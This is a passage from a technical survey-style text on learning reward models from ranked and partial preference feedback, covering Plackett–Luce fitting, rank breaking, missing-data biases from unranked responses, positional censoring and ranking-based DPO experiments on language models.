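The cap on best-only choices has a counterpart in the theory of adaptive learning, where an algorithm uses each answer to decide what to show next. In *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) study an algorithm that shows $m$ of $n$ items in each round. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must name a nearly best item, defined as one that would beat the best item with probability above $1/2-\epsilon$.

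If each answer names only a winner, the number of rounds needed in the worst case grows as

$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta,$$

whatever the value of $m$. Showing more items tests more of them at once, but each then has a smaller chance of winning, and the two effects cancel. If each answer ranks the top $k$ items, the requirement falls by a factor of $k$. Saha and Gopalan give algorithms that achieve both rates up to logarithmic factors. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds that winners from larger sets give no faster rate than pairs when the goal is to rank all the items, too.

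The factor of $k$ describes how the requirement scales, but the exact gain is smaller. By the information formula, the top three of nine responses carry 2.95 times as much information as a best-only choice. A full ranking of four carries only 2.56 times as much, because its last choices are among few responses.

The worst case here is a set of nearly equal items. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) shows that larger sets help when one item stands out. Its bound on the number of rounds is proportional to the average of the $m$ largest weights, scaled so that the best item has weight 1. This average is close to 1 if the items are nearly equal and close to $1/m$ if one item dwarfs the rest. For A, B, C and D, it is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125)/4 ≈ 0.47. A clear favorite wins almost every round, and each win counts against all its rivals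 at once. Large sets therefore help find an outstanding response, but they don't make it easier to order several similar ones.

Proof that longer rankings help in reinforcement learning took longer to arrive. According to *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025), earlier guarantees for learning from rankings did not improve as the rankings grew longer, and some got worse. That was a weakness of the proofs, since a learner can always ignore the extra places. Lee and colleagues prove a guarantee that improves with the number of options ranked.

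*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared rankings with best-only choices on two robot control tasks, using 25 queries each. Rankings did better at the same number of options, and a ranking of three did as well as a choice from five. The formula instead puts the ranking of three ahead, at 2.33 comparisons against 1.6 for the choice from five, but it assumes equally good options.

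Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had an AI model rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by the arm's progress on a task. In each of three environments, training on rankings of at least one of these lengths matched or beat pairwise training. This is weak evidence for longer rankings, because it compares the best of three lengths with the pairwise methods, and no single length was best in all three environments.

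### Which responses labelers see together

The formula also assumes that every labeler sees all $m$ responses. When there are too many to rank at once, each labeler ranks a subset, and precision depends on how the subsets overlap. Hajek and colleagues describe this overlap with a graph in which each response is a point and a line joins two responses if some labeler ranked both. Their bound on the total squared error is proportional to $\sum_{i\ge2} 1/\lambda_i$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues, in increasing order, of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records how strongly the points are connected. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, so the sum omits it. If $\lambda_2$ is small, the graph is nearly split into separate parts, and the data provide little information about how one part compares with the other.

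If the graph is disconnected, the bound is infinite. Responses to different prompts lie in separate parts of the graph, so no ranking can reveal the prompt-specific constant.

Within a prompt, the layout is up to the developer. Take nine equally good responses and 800 pairwise comparisons:

| Layout of the 800 comparisons | Largest standard error of any difference |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all 36 pairs | 0.20 |
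| One response compared with each of the others | 0.28 |
| A chain: 1 with 2, 2 with 3, up to 8 with 9 | 0.57 |

In the chain, neighbors are compared as precisely as under the even spread, but errors accumulate along it, and the comparison between the two ends has eight times the variance. Khetan and Oh also find that, for long lists, chains are a poor design and that random sets, or sets that all share one item, are close to optimal. In their simulations, however, the layouts gave similar errors when the utilities were random. The chain's error grew with the number of items only when they chose the utilities to expose its weakness.

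Random sets are therefore a safe default. Hajek and colleagues prove that they come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible assignment, assuming that Plackett–Luce holds and the utilities stay within a fixed range. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, try to improve on random sets by calculating which sets would be most informative. Because 100 responses contain more than 3.9 million sets of four, their algorithm searches only a random sample of the sets at each step.

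### How much the fitting method keeps

A developer can also lose information after collecting it. Han and Xu compare three ways of estimating utilities. The full likelihood uses the probability of the whole ranking, and the marginal likelihood uses only the top places. The quasi-likelihood is the splitting into pairs that InstructGPT's developers used. Han and Xu prove that all three converge on the true utilities as the number of items grows, if the utilities and set sizes are bounded and the sets connect the items well enough. (Splitting partial rankings carelessly can introduce bias.)

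The quasi-likelihood loses little precision compared with the full likelihood. Han and Xu show that maximizing it means choosing utilities whose predicted average ranks match the observed ones. For $m$ equally good responses, the variance of a random rank then implies that a ranking split into pairs is as informative as $3m(m-1)/(2(m+1))$ comparisons. With four responses, this is 3.6 comparisons, compared with 3.83 for the full likelihood. With nine, the figures are 10.8 and 12.34.

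The error bars are affected more. Software that treats the 36 pairs from each ranking of nine as independent will report standard errors that are too small by a factor of $\sqrt{36/10.8}$, or about 1.8. For rankings of four, the factor is 1.3. A developer who relies on these standard errors would stop collecting data too early.

Correct standard errors for the full likelihood can take a lot of computation. Han and Xu's formula sums over every possible order of the ranked places, which means 504 orders for the top three of nine items and 362,880 for all nine. Their test data were horse races with up to 14 runners, which can finish in about 87 billion orders, and they abandoned the full likelihood for those data. A common shortcut uses the curvature of the likelihood at the observed rankings, which needs only one term per place.

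Best-only data are simpler to analyze. Fan, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons*, prove that top choices recover utilities with the same order of accuracy as full rankings. However, "the same order" ignores constant factors, and they treat the number of items per set as a constant. They acknowledge that top choices give a larger variance than full rankings, by a factor that grows with set size. By the information formula, this factor is 2.6 for sets of four and 6.9 for sets of nine, so matching the accuracy of full rankings would require a labeling budget larger by the same factor.

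Fan and colleagues also turn the estimates into confidence intervals for ranks. They build intervals for all the utility differences at once, then count how many items are clearly better or worse than each item. In the running example, after 100 best-only choices, D would typically be clearly below A and B but not C, so its interval would cover third and fourth place. After 100 full rankings, the interval would usually contain only fourth place.

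Their method requires several judgments of each set, so developers can't apply it directly to typical preference datasets, which have only one per set. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) addresses the same top-choice problem and constructs confidence sets that don't require a large sample.

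## Fitting a reward model to partial rankings

To fit a reward model to top-k rankings, a developer looks for the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability of a top-k ranking is a product of k choices, so its negative logarithm is a sum of k terms:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(u_{y_i} - \log\sum_{j\in R_i} e^{u_j}\Big).$$

Here $y_i$ is the response in place $i$, and $R_i$ is the set of responses still available for that place, including $y_i$ itself. This is the top-k loss, which is the usual pairwise loss when there are only two responses. When k = 1, it compares one winner with all the others. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models on complex instructions, uses this form with one good response and several unranked bad ones.

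Each training step moves the scores in the direction that lowers the loss. At each choice, the chosen response's score rises in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave it, and the score of every response passed over falls in proportion to its own probability. If an untrained model scores A, B, C and D equally and the labeler answers "A, then B", the first choice raises A by 3/4 and lowers the other three by 1/4 each. The second raises B by 2/3 and lowers C and D by 1/3 each. The total changes are +0.75 for A, +0.42 for B, and −0.58 each for C and D. C and D change by the same amount because the labeler didn't rank one above the other. Over many answers, the increases and decreases balance once the model's predicted win rate for each response matches the actual rate.

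### Breaking a ranking into pairs

The other standard method, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is rank breaking, which splits each ranking into pairs and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them. It is convenient because software for pairs already exists and almost any partial order implies some pairs. But some selections of pairs give the wrong utilities even with unlimited data.

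Pairing a known winner with every other response preserves the odds between responses. Suppose labelers pick the best of A, B and C, whose weights are 4, 2 and 1. They pick A 4/7 of the time and B 2/7 of the time. If the winner counts as beating both others, A beats B twice as often as B beats A, which matches the true odds. The same holds for each later place in an ordered top-k ranking, since each is a new choice among the remaining responses.

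Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, prove that under Plackett–Luce, the selected pairs recover the true utilities if and only if each response that counts as a winner counts equally against everything ranked below it. A developer can weight winners differently by place, or give a place no weight, as long as each winner's comparisons with lower-ranked responses all have the same weight.

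Keeping only the top and bottom of each ranking breaks this rule. In full rankings of A, B and C, the order A, B, C is eight times as common as C, B, A, so the odds of A over C in the top-and-bottom pairs are 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The fitted weights tend to 8 : 2.4 : 1.

The rule also depends on Gumbel noise. Zhao and Xia prove that if the noise is normally distributed, the only valid selection is all the pairs from a full ranking, weighted equally. That selection is also valid under Gumbel noise, because every pair enters the data regardless of which item ranks higher. Splitting complete rankings into all their pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, is therefore safer than splitting partial rankings.

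### The best two of three

Suppose labelers mark the best two of A, B and C without ordering them, and the developer counts each marked response as beating the unmarked one. The unmarked response is the one that would come last in a full ranking, so its probabilities are

$$P(\text{C last}) = \tfrac47\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac27\cdot\tfrac45 = \tfrac{64}{105},$$

$$P(\text{B last}) = \tfrac47\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac17\cdot\tfrac46 = \tfrac{30}{105},$$

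$$P(\text{A last}) = \tfrac27\cdot\tfrac15+\tfrac17\cdot\tfrac26 = \tfrac{11}{105}.$$

A counts as beating B whenever B is last, and B counts as beating A whenever A is last. In 105 typical answers, the pairs come out as follows:

| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Odds in the data | True odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 11 | 2.73 | 2 |
| A and C | 64 | 11 | 5.82 | 4 |
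| B and C | 64 | 30 | 2.13 | 2 |

A Bradley–Terry model can match all three odds exactly, because 2.73 × 2.13 = 5.82. The fitted weights therefore tend to 64/11 : 64/30 : 1, or about 5.8 : 2.1 : 1, instead of 4 : 2 : 1. Because the fit is exact, the check for loops in the log-odds would not reveal the problem.

The error arises because the data include a comparison between A and B only when one of them comes last. A wins 73% of those comparisons. In the other 61% of answers, labelers mark both, and A would have beaten B only 62.5% of the time. Leaving out these closer comparisons makes A look better than it is.

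The fitted order is still correct, so best-of-N sampling from these three responses would be unaffected. But the fitted gap in utility between A and B is 1.00 instead of 0.69, and reinforcement learning depends on the size of such gaps. With a penalty of strength β = 1 and a reference model that writes the three responses equally often, the trained model would write A 65% of the time instead of 57%. Asking labelers for the worst of three gives the same data, so a developer who collects worst responses to learn about bad answers can't use this shortcut either.

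Datasets that turn accepted and rejected responses into pairs carry the same risk. If a labeler accepts A and B and rejects C and D, the dataset contains four pairs, each with an accepted winner and a rejected loser. Whether these pairs mislead depends on how the labeler decided. Suppose first that the labeler judges each response separately and accepts it with probability $w/(1+w)$. The labeler is then exactly twice as likely to accept A and reject B as to do the reverse, so the pairs are sound.

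Suppose instead that the labeler ranks the four responses and draws a line through the ranking, and that the line's position varies as if it were a fifth response with weight 1. For A to pass and B to fail, A must rank above the line and B below it. The odds for that pair become (4 × 5)/(2 × 3), or 3.3. The fitted weights for A, B, C and D approach about 27 : 8 : 2.7 : 1, while the true ratios are 8 : 4 : 2 : 1. A labeler who reads four responses side by side plausibly does something between these two cases. In both cases, prompts on which the labeler accepts or rejects everything produce no pairs.

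### Repairing the shortcut

Khetan and Oh repair rank breaking by keeping only the pairs in which a "separator" beats a response below it. A separator is a response whose exact place is known, so every other response is clearly above or below it. If a separator holds place $p$ among $m$ responses, each of the pairs it wins gets a weight of $1/(m-p)$. If a labeler ranks A first and B second among four responses, A's three pairs each get a weight of 1/3 and B's two pairs each get 1/2, so the weights for each choice add up to 1.

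Any weights that are equal within a place give the right utilities in the limit, and Khetan and Oh chose these weights to minimize their bound on the error. In their simulations of top-k lists, the weighted pairs were as accurate as the top-k likelihood and more accurate than equally weighted pairs. Zhao and Xia simulated full rankings of ten items and found that a method based on the full likelihood was still more accurate, though slower.

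The remedy isn't really needed for ordered top-k rankings, since the top-k loss is just as easy to compute. It helps with answers whose exact likelihood is harder to compute. For example, if a labeler reveals only which item came tenth, the exact likelihood sums over all 362,880 orders of the nine items above it, while the remedy uses only the pairs between the tenth item and those below it.

But the remedy doesn't work when the answer gives only the best two of three. Neither A nor B has a known rank, and C has nothing below it, so the developer would have to discard the whole answer. In a second paper, *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016), Khetan and Oh keep such answers by using the probability that the whole marked set outranks the rest. For A and B over C, that probability is the 64/105 calculated above. Fitting it to the data recovers the ratio 4 : 2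 : 1 as the number of answers grows.

Computation grows quickly with the size of a set, because a set of $s$ marked responses has $s!$ possible orders. Khetan and Oh let the analyst choose a limit M and drop any set larger than M. In their simulation, each labeler saw 32 of 256 items and revealed the best one, then the next two as an unordered group, then unordered groups of three, four and five. For each M from 1 to 5, the error fell in inverse proportion to the number of labelers, and a larger M gave a smaller error. When they used every implied pair instead, the error stopped falling.

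With few labelers, however, the biased pairs helped because they used comparisons that the fits with a small M discarded, and the reduction in variance outweighed the added bias. This is a reason to prefer biased pairs to discarding data, but not a reason to prefer them to the exact likelihood. In the three-response example, counting pairs and the exact likelihood use the same counts of unmarked responses. When the three responses are nearly equal in quality, counting pairs enlarges every estimated difference by about 25%, including differences that are only noise, so it has more bias and more variance than the exact likelihood.

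Khetan and Oh tested the set likelihood on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, hiding the order within the top group and within the bottom group. For top groups of up to six, the fit was about as accurate as one that used the order within the top group, and more accurate than one that used biased pairs. This agrees with the earlier calculation that order within the top places adds little information.

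For feedback on language models, computation is a poor excuse for biased pairs. Labelers rarely see more than nine responses, and even the best four of nine have only 24 possible orders. The race between alarm clocks also gives a formula that avoids listing the orders. If $S$ is the marked set and $W$ is the total weight of the unmarked responses, the probability that every clock in $S$ rings before any other is

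$$P(S \text{ above the rest}) = \int_0^\infty W e^{-Wt}\prod_{i\in S}\big(1-e^{-w_i t}\big)\,dt.$$

For A and B over C, this equals 1 − 1/5 − 1/3 + 1/7 = 64/105, as before.

### Full likelihood or pairs

With complete rankings, the full likelihood and the pairwise likelihood both converge on the true reward function, so the choice between them depends on precision. Zhu and colleagues tested their theoretical result in simulations with rankings of four and nine responses, reward functions with three random features, and between 10 and 500 rankings. The full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four. Their finite-sample guarantees instead favor the pairwise likelihood, because the bound for the full likelihood grows with the square of the number of responses and the pairwise bound does not. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a loose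 proof, and the simulations support that explanation.

They also show that the fitting method can matter less than which responses the data cover. In one problem with four possible responses, the response with the highest fitted reward is, on average, worse than the best one by at least a fixed amount, however many comparisons the developer collects. A response that rarely appears in the data can get a high score by luck. If the developer subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each score before choosing, the shortfall shrinks toward zero as the data grow.

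Evidence from practice is less favorable to the full likelihood. Katkuri and colleagues report that Lee, Yi and Oh found that, on the same rankings, rank breaking could run faster and perform better than the Plackett–Luce fit. A modest statistical advantage can easily disappear when the model is only approximately true or the optimization is difficult.

Both methods have a further problem when each prompt has only one ranking. The last-place response never wins, so lowering its score always raises the likelihood, and no finite score is best. For pairs, Zhao and Xia prove that the best-fitting utilities are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. In practice, a reward model uses the same network for all prompts, and early stopping or a penalty on large scores keeps the scores finite, so the size of the gaps between scores partly reflects those training choices.

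### Tests on language models

Tang and Feng's Ranked Choice Preference Optimization adapts the top-k loss to DPO by replacing each utility $u_i$ with DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It works with best-only or top-k feedback. Besides Plackett–Luce, they try a Mallows model, in which only a response's position among those offered matters. Each step down the true order multiplies the chance of being chosen by a constant $\phi$. With $\phi = 0.5$, A, B, C and D get the same first-choice shares as in the running example. But A beats D only 67% of the time, the same as A beats B, whereas under Plackett–Luce A beats D 89% of the time.

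For each of about 64,000 prompts, the language model wrote five responses, which were ranked by a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, rather than by people. Ordinary DPO received only the top and bottom responses. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on Arena-Hard and a similar benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, with another AI model as the judge. The length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

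| Training method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| DPO, top against bottom | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 |
| SimPO, a DPO variant | 44.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 |
| Plackett–Luce, best only | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
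| Mallows, one pair | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| Mallows, best only | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |

In Tang and Feng's results, top-two feedback beats best-only feedback with the Mallows loss but is about equal to it with Plackett–Luce, although they conclude that top-two feedback is generally better. The choice of loss had more effect than the choice of feedback, since the Mallows loss with a single pair beat Plackett–Luce with the top two on both raw win rates. Most of the best ranking-based method's lead over DPO disappears after correcting for response length, falling from 12.8 points on the raw AlpacaEval score to 0.7. SimPO beats both on the corrected score.

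The advantage also depends on the judge. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers for the scores in the table. When Tang and Feng had GPT-5-mini judge the Arena-Hard answers, DPO scored 25.9% and the Mallows top-two method 25.8%. On Gemma-2-9B, the Mallows method kept a small lead under GPT-5-mini, 51.0% against 49.4%, but the confidence intervals overlap. On Mistral-7B, the Mallows method scored well above DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval, 29.6% against 23.3%, but the two were level on Arena-Hard.

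DPO on all the implied pairs did worst of the trained methods in the table and took 11.5 hours to train, compared with 3.5 for the ranked losses and 1.5 for ordinary DPO. Biased rank breaking can't explain the poor result. Knowing the top two of five responses implies seven pairs, which compare each of the two with every response ranked below it, and Zhao and Xia's theorem allows that selection. Perhaps the model overfitted from seeing the same five responses in seven comparisons, or the many close pairs weakened the effect of the clear ones.

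Ranking more places brought no clear gain. With the Mallows loss and five responses, the raw AlpacaEval scores for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 were 51.2%, 53.0%, 52.6% and 51.1%, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to order and so add noise. That is plausible for human rankings, but the rankings in this experiment did not come from people. Another possibility is that, with 64,000 prompts, precision was not what limited performance. In another test, the Mallows top-two method matched the AlpacaEval scores of fully trained DPO with about 40% of the data, as one would expect if rankings help mainly when data are scarce. However, that test changed the loss as well as the feedback.

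Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. They trained three models with ordinary DPO and with its Plackett–Luce version for the same number of optimization steps, then checked how well the order of the models' probabilities matched the target ranking. The Plackett–Luce version did better on all three models, but the rank correlation rose by only 0.005 to 0.014, for example from 0.100 to 0.113 on one model.

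Haldar and colleagues got larger gains by dropping the choice model. Their method treats higher-ranked responses as samples from a preferred distribution and lower-ranked ones as samples from a dispreferred one, and trains the language model to separate the two. It gives extra weight to pairs that are far apart in the ranking, which would violate Zhao and Xia's rule for a Bradley–Terry fit. The guarantee is weaker, because they prove only that the scores preserve the order of the responses, not the sizes of the gaps. After training with one version of this method, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave answers that beat the original model's 81% of the time, compared with 59% for Tang and Feng's Mallows loss and 57% for Plackett–Luce. Mallows also beat Plackett–Luce on the other three models tested.

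Unlike Tang and Feng, they found that longer rankings helped both to recover the whole order and to identify the best response. But they had kept only rankings in which neighboring responses had clearly different scores, which removes the near-ties that make lower places hard to order. Their rankings also came from the Skywork reward model.

Such a ranker always puts the same responses in the same order, whereas the Plackett–Luce model infers the size of a gap from how often labelers disagree. Katkuri and colleagues cite a result by Xu and Kankanhalli that when preferences are nearly certain, a small change in one probability can greatly alter the predictions of both Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce for other pairs, though Plackett–Luce is less sensitive. Human rankings, by contrast, will include some mistaken orders. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) accounts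 for these mistakes by also training on the order with the highest loss under the current scores, which ranks the responses from lowest-scored to highest-scored.

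## When responses go unranked because they are bad

The top-k loss is safe when the developer fixes k in advance. C and D then have no individual ranks because the developer asked for only the top two responses. Often, though, nobody fixes k. Labelers rank whatever they think is worth ranking, skip a prompt, or call two responses equal, and the developer has to guess why the other rankings are missing. If labelers leave responses out because they are bad, the remaining comparisons can make those responses look better than they are.

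### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians usually assume that each labeler has a complete ranking in mind and that some process hides part of it. The hidden part is missing completely at random if the process does not depend on the ranking, missing at random if the process depends only on the part that stays visible, and missing not at random if the process also depends on the hidden part.

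A computer that picks two of the four responses by lot and shows only those leaves the other comparisons missing completely at random. Sibony, Clémençon and Jakubowicz (2016), in *A Multiresolution Analysis Framework for the Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Rankings*, describe this case as a full ranking of which only an independently chosen subset of items remains visible. They find the assumption realistic when circumstances fix the options, such as the stock of a particular shop, and unrealistic when people choose what to rate, because their tastes guide the choice. (They call this independence "missing at random", so the terms vary between papers.)

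Nakamura, Yano and Komaki (2019), in *Learning partially ranked data based on graph regularization*, give a precise definition for top-k rankings. Let $\pi$ be the labeler's complete ranking and $t$ the number of places the labeler fills in. The probability of a visible ranking $\tau$ of length $t$ is

$$P(\tau)=\sum_{\pi\in[\tau]}P(t\mid\pi)\,P(\pi),$$

where $[\tau]$ is the set of complete rankings that begin with $\tau$. The rest is missing at random if $P(t\mid\pi)$ is the same for every ranking in that set. It then moves outside the sum as a constant factor, and the developer can estimate the utilities without modeling why labelers stopped. A fixed top-k ranking always meets this condition, since $t=k$ whatever the labeler thinks.

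When the cut is unknown, the condition may fail. In a 1980 American Psychological Association election, 15,549 voters could rank five candidates, but 5,838 named just one and 5,141 ranked all five. Someone who names only one candidate may dislike the other four, be indifferent between them, or know nothing about them. *Causal Inference with Ranking Data* (2022) treats such ballots as a selection problem, in which an unobserved factor, such as how good a candidate seems, affects both whether a voter ranks the candidate and in which place. Many methods assume there is no such problem. For example, *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) fills in the missing ranks at random, consistent with the ranks the person gave. That works if the length of the list gives no further information about the hidden order.

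Nakamura and colleagues instead estimate the stopping probabilities along with the rankings. Five items have 120 possible complete rankings, each with its own stopping probabilities, so they add a penalty that keeps these probabilities similar for similar rankings. In one simulation, their method beat one that assumes data are missing at random when that assumption was false, and did worse when it was true. On the election data, their method predicted other ballots better once it had 1,000 or more ballots to learn from. But those ballots were also partial, so the test can't show whether the method guessed the hidden preferences correctly.

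### Ranking only what passes

Consider B (weight 2) and D (weight 0.5), and let the option of rejecting everything (weight 1) act as a line through the ranking. The labeler ranks the responses above the line and leaves out the rest. In the race between alarm clocks, the line has its own clock, and the labeler stops writing when it rings. The labeler writes "B, then D" with probability (2/3.5) × (0.5/1.5) = 4/21, or 20 times in 105. The other answers follow in the same way:

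| What the labeler writes | Times in 105 answers |
|---|---|
| B, then D | 20 |
| D, then B | 10 |
| B only | 40 |
| D only | 5 |
| Nothing | 30 |

An analyst who keeps only the answers that rank both responses finds 20 wins for B and 10 for D. The odds come out as 2, although the true odds are 4. In general, the odds among these answers are

$$\frac{w_B+1}{w_D+1}=\frac{2+1}{0.5+1}=2.$$

The filter removes a larger share of B's wins than of D's. B comes first in 60 answers, but D also passes in only 20 of them, so the analyst keeps a third of B's wins. D comes first in 15 answers, and B also passes in 10 of them, so the analyst keeps two thirds of D's. The remaining data include D only when the labeler found it acceptable.

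The distortion grows as the responses get worse. The true odds for A and D are 8. If all the weights were ten times larger, making every response acceptable, the filter would give odds of 6.8. If they were ten times smaller, making every response unacceptable, it would give odds of 1.3, so bad responses to a prompt would look almost equally good.

Keeping only the answers in which one response passes and the other fails causes the opposite error, as it did with the earlier pairs of accepted and rejected responses. The answers that remain favor B by 40 to 5, or 8 to 1.

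The correct odds return when the analyst places unranked responses below the line. "B only" then counts as a win for B over D, "D only" as a win for D, and the totals are 60 and 15, or 4 to 1. The same repair works for longer lists. If a labeler ranks A and B and leaves out C and D, the probability of that answer is

$$\frac{4}{8.5}\times\frac{2}{4.5}\times\frac{1}{2.5}\approx 0.084.$$

Each denominator includes the line's weight of 1, and the last factor is the probability that the line comes before both C and D. Fitting this likelihood recovers the ratios between the responses' weights and their position relative to the line.

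Placing unranked responses below the line gives a result that doesn't depend much on how the line moves. If the line were fixed, so that the labeler accepted a response whenever its perceived utility exceeded 0, this method would still give odds of exactly 4, while keeping only the answers that rank both responses would give odds of 1.6.

Whether the data are missing at random therefore depends on what the analyst knows. Under this model, the chance that the labeler stops ranking depends only on which responses remain, and the analyst can work that out from the visible part of the ranking. The data are missing at random if the analyst knows that "unranked" means "below the line". If the analyst reads it as "never compared", the same data are missing not at random, because D's absence depends on how D seemed to the labeler. The labeling form should distinguish responses the labeler rejected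 from those the labeler didn't read.

### Dropping the "neither" answers

Suppose the labeler instead picks B, D or "neither is acceptable" with probabilities 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. If the developer discards every "neither" answer, B still wins four times as often as D, because of the independence property.

If the developer discards the answers that reject both responses, they lose the information about how good the responses are relative to the acceptability threshold. With those answers, the developer can see that labelers choose B twice as often as they reject both responses, so B's weight is twice the threshold's.

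This reassuring result about the odds fails when labelers differ in both strictness and taste. Imagine 100 strict labelers with medical training and 100 lenient ones without it:

| Labelers | Choose B | Choose D | Choose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18 | 2 | 80 |
| Lenient | 32 | 48 | 20 |

The independence property holds exactly within each group. The strict labelers prefer B by 9 to 1, and the lenient ones, who like D's simple reassurance, prefer D by 3 to 2. If all 200 had to choose, 130 would choose B. After the developer drops the "neither" answers, B and D are tied at 50 each.

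The error arises because the people who reject both responses have different preferences from those who accept one. This is likely for a medical question, where the knowledge that leads someone to reject D also leads them to rank it low. Differences in strictness alone would not cause the error. If both groups preferred B by 4 to 1, so would any mixture of the people who remained.

Placing the unranked responses below the line doesn't help here, because a labeler who rejects both gives no order between them. Without further assumptions, the 100 "neither" answers leave B's share anywhere between 25% and 75%. A developer can narrow that range by asking a random sample of labelers to rank even the responses they reject, then checking whether these rankings match the voluntary ones.

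### Cuts that depend on position

*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) studies what can still be inferred under rank-dependent coarsening, which hides positions in a ranking regardless of which responses occupy them. A random draw selects positions from a full ranking, and the analyst sees only the responses in those positions, in order. A top-k list is the special case in which the draw always selects the first k positions.

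They work through an example with weights 14, 5 and 1, in which the record shows only which item came first and which came second:

| Pair of weights | True odds | Odds in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 14 and 5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 14 and 1 | 14 | 3.2 |
| 5 and 1 | 5 | 1.3 |

The weak item appears only when it has done unusually well, as D did above. The calculation for B and D is the same, with the rejection option as the third item.

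All three odds in the record are too small, but they still favor the better item. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues prove that under Plackett–Luce, when the record consists of pairs, the better item wins more than half of the observed comparisons whichever positions the process selects. A method that uses only which item in each pair wins the majority of comparisons therefore recovers the correct order with enough data. One such method, Copeland's, ranks items by the number of rivals they beat.

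If rankings don't follow the Plackett–Luce model, the inferred order can be reversed. In one counterexample, 80% of rankings put an item first and 20% put it last. If the data include only the second and third of three positions, that item appears only when it is last, so it loses every comparison. A response that most labelers love and a few hate could be ranked too low in the same way if the data came mainly from complaints about bad responses.

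Migali, Genalti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings*, generalize this idea to what they call positional censoring, in which a process selects pairs of positions to compare. For example, a labeler might compare the first response with the second and the third with the fourth, but neither of the top two with either of the bottom two. The rule for selecting pairs can change from one answer to the next, but it must be independent of the ranking.

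Their algorithm, PIRATE, tries to find the best k items and their order. For each pair, it counts how often each item wins when the record compares them. Once the lead is too large to be plausibly due to chance, PIRATE draws an arrow from the winner to the loser. If arrows lead from A to B and from B to C, it ranks A above C even if the record never compares them. It stops when the arrows put k items in a definite order above all the others. Migali and colleagues prove that PIRATE eventually stops and is correct with any chosen probability below 1, provided that the ranking model satisfies two conditions.

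One condition, strict complete consensus, requires that swapping any two items out of their true order makes a ranking less probable. The other, full support, requires every ranking to have a nonzero probability. Plackett–Luce satisfies both if no two weights are equal.

Two impossibility theorems show why PIRATE needs these conditions. For the theorem on consensus, Migali and colleagues construct a three-item model where the second-best and third-best items win equally often. If the record contains only winners, swapping those two items leaves the data unchanged, so no method can order them. For the theorem on full support, every labeler gives the same ranking, so the best item always wins and no method can recover the order of the other two from the winners. An AI judge that always ranks the same responses in the same order would create this problem if a developer recorded only its first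 choice.

Several standard methods give a wrong order under positional censoring even with unlimited data:

- **Pivoting** ranks items by how often each beats a common reference item. In an example with three items and only the top two positions visible, the second-best item wins 30% of its observed comparisons with the best, while the worst wins 40%. Pivoting on the best item therefore puts the worst above the second-best.
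- **Rank Centrality** scores items by how often a random walk visits them when it tends to move from losers to winners. When one item dominates, the walk spends most of its time there, and the same misleading win rates decide the order of the others.
- **Borda count**, in the version Migali and colleagues test, uses the share of answers in which an item wins a comparison, among those in which it appears in one. Suppose the record compares first with second and third with fourth, and two strong items nearly always take the top two places. The best item then wins about half the time, while the third-best wins almost always and so ranks above it.

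In simulations with Plackett–Luce rankings of ten items and pairs chosen at random, PIRATE performed about as well as Rank Centrality, Borda count and a Bradley–Terry fit. Migali and colleagues then simulated 15 items and recorded only the order of the top three and the order of the bottom three. In runs of up to about ten million answers, only PIRATE recovered the true order. This counts against a conjecture by Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues, whose smaller experiments suggested that a Bradley–Terry fit would also preserve the order. On real sushi rankings with the same censoring, PIRATE was only slightly better than the other methods, which Migali and colleagues attribute to the small amount of data.

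The number of answers PIRATE needs is a serious limit. It grows roughly in inverse proportion to how often a pair appears multiplied by the square of the winner's lead. If only the first and second places are recorded for A, B, C and D, this formula implies that telling A from B takes about 4.5 times as many answers as with full rankings, and telling C from D takes about 4,100 times as many. Bad responses rarely reach the top two, and when both do, the winner has almost no lead.

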